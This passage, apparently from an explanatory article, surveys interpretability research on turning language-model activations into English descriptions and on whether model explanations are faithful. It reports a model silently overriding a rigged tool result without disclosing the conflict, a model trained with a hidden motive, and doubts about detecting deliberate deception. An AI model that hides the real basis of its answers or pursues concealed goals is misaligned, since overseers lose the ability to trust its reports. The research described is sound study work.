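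Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split up the weights themselves, looking for small components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Their method tests whether the other components are really unneeded by removing them in whatever combination does the most damage to the output. By editing some components by hand, they could change the model's behaviour as they intended. But their model had 67 million weights, about a hundredth as many as even a small modern language model. Attribution graphs work on much larger models, but take so much expert labour that researchers usually study one example at a time.

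### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes a model's activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to explain. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing

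average of (distance between the original and the reconstructed activation)²

The researchers measure success by the share of variation explained. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could score well by using a private code, in which words don't have their usual meaning. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

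They also tested whether the model's behaviour would change to match an edited description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the lines made little sense.

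In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 never gave the reason for its answer. Researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the start and outweighed the one for the tool's result.

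In a larger test, automated investigators tried to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators without access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### Why a good reconstruction can be a bad description

The training does not reward a description for being true, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contained enough information to identify the activation. In the lender's files, a high income and a premium card always go together, so a verbalizer could write "holds a premium card" whenever the activation represented high income, and the reconstructor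 would recover the activation perfectly. That description would not tell an applicant what the model had used.

Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. One description of the rhyme referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about the general theme of a text are right more often than claims about details, and claims that recur at several points in the text are more reliable than those that appear once. Anyone can catch an invented phrase by checking the prompt, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect.

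More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly constant as Anthropic trained its systems. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported claims became more common during ordinary training in three families of openly available models. They slowed this increase by rewarding descriptions that distinguish between whole ranges of possible activations instead of identifying a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model. They extended the method to use activations from several layers and positions, work better on long transcripts and make fewer false claims. They also found that some test results could improve early in training and then get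 worse if training continued for a long time.

A true description of a model's activation may not give the reason for the model's decision. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation, and explicitly leaves open whether the claim describes what the model computes next. An activation might contain the information that an applicant is a woman without the decision depending on it. The doctors seemed to miss a similar distinction in their own decisions, confusing facts they had read with facts they had used.

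Descriptions of a model's activations and experiments on its inputs can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Arcuschin and colleagues' procedure can test only the facts that someone or something proposes. If descriptions of a lender's model kept mentioning applicants' religion, an investigator would have a reason to change the religion in a few thousand applications and count the reversed decisions. The count would be the evidence, even if the descriptions were inaccurate. The computation required limits this approach, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of words for each activation and a single long file produces thousands of activations.

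### Models released in late 2026

The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and most of those that Arcuschin and colleagues tested are older. Developers' own reports provide little evidence about newer models. The review *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently. Google DeepMind has studied the subject in separate research but doesn't systematically include it in the safety reports for its most advanced models.

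Developers have also begun to train models to write more faithful reasoning, for instance by rewarding reasoning that helps an observer predict the model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that such training improves one measure of faithfulness but may not improve others. A model whose reasoning helps an observer predict the next case could still leave out a small influence such as religion. Researchers cannot yet rely on examining the network directly instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, says it is unclear whether current methods can detect the most serious failures, such as deliberate deception.

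A lender that wants to compare the newest models would therefore have to run the tests itself. It could measure how well each model's explanations predict its decisions on similar files, and then change details such as the applicant's religion or writing style to look for influences that the explanations omit.
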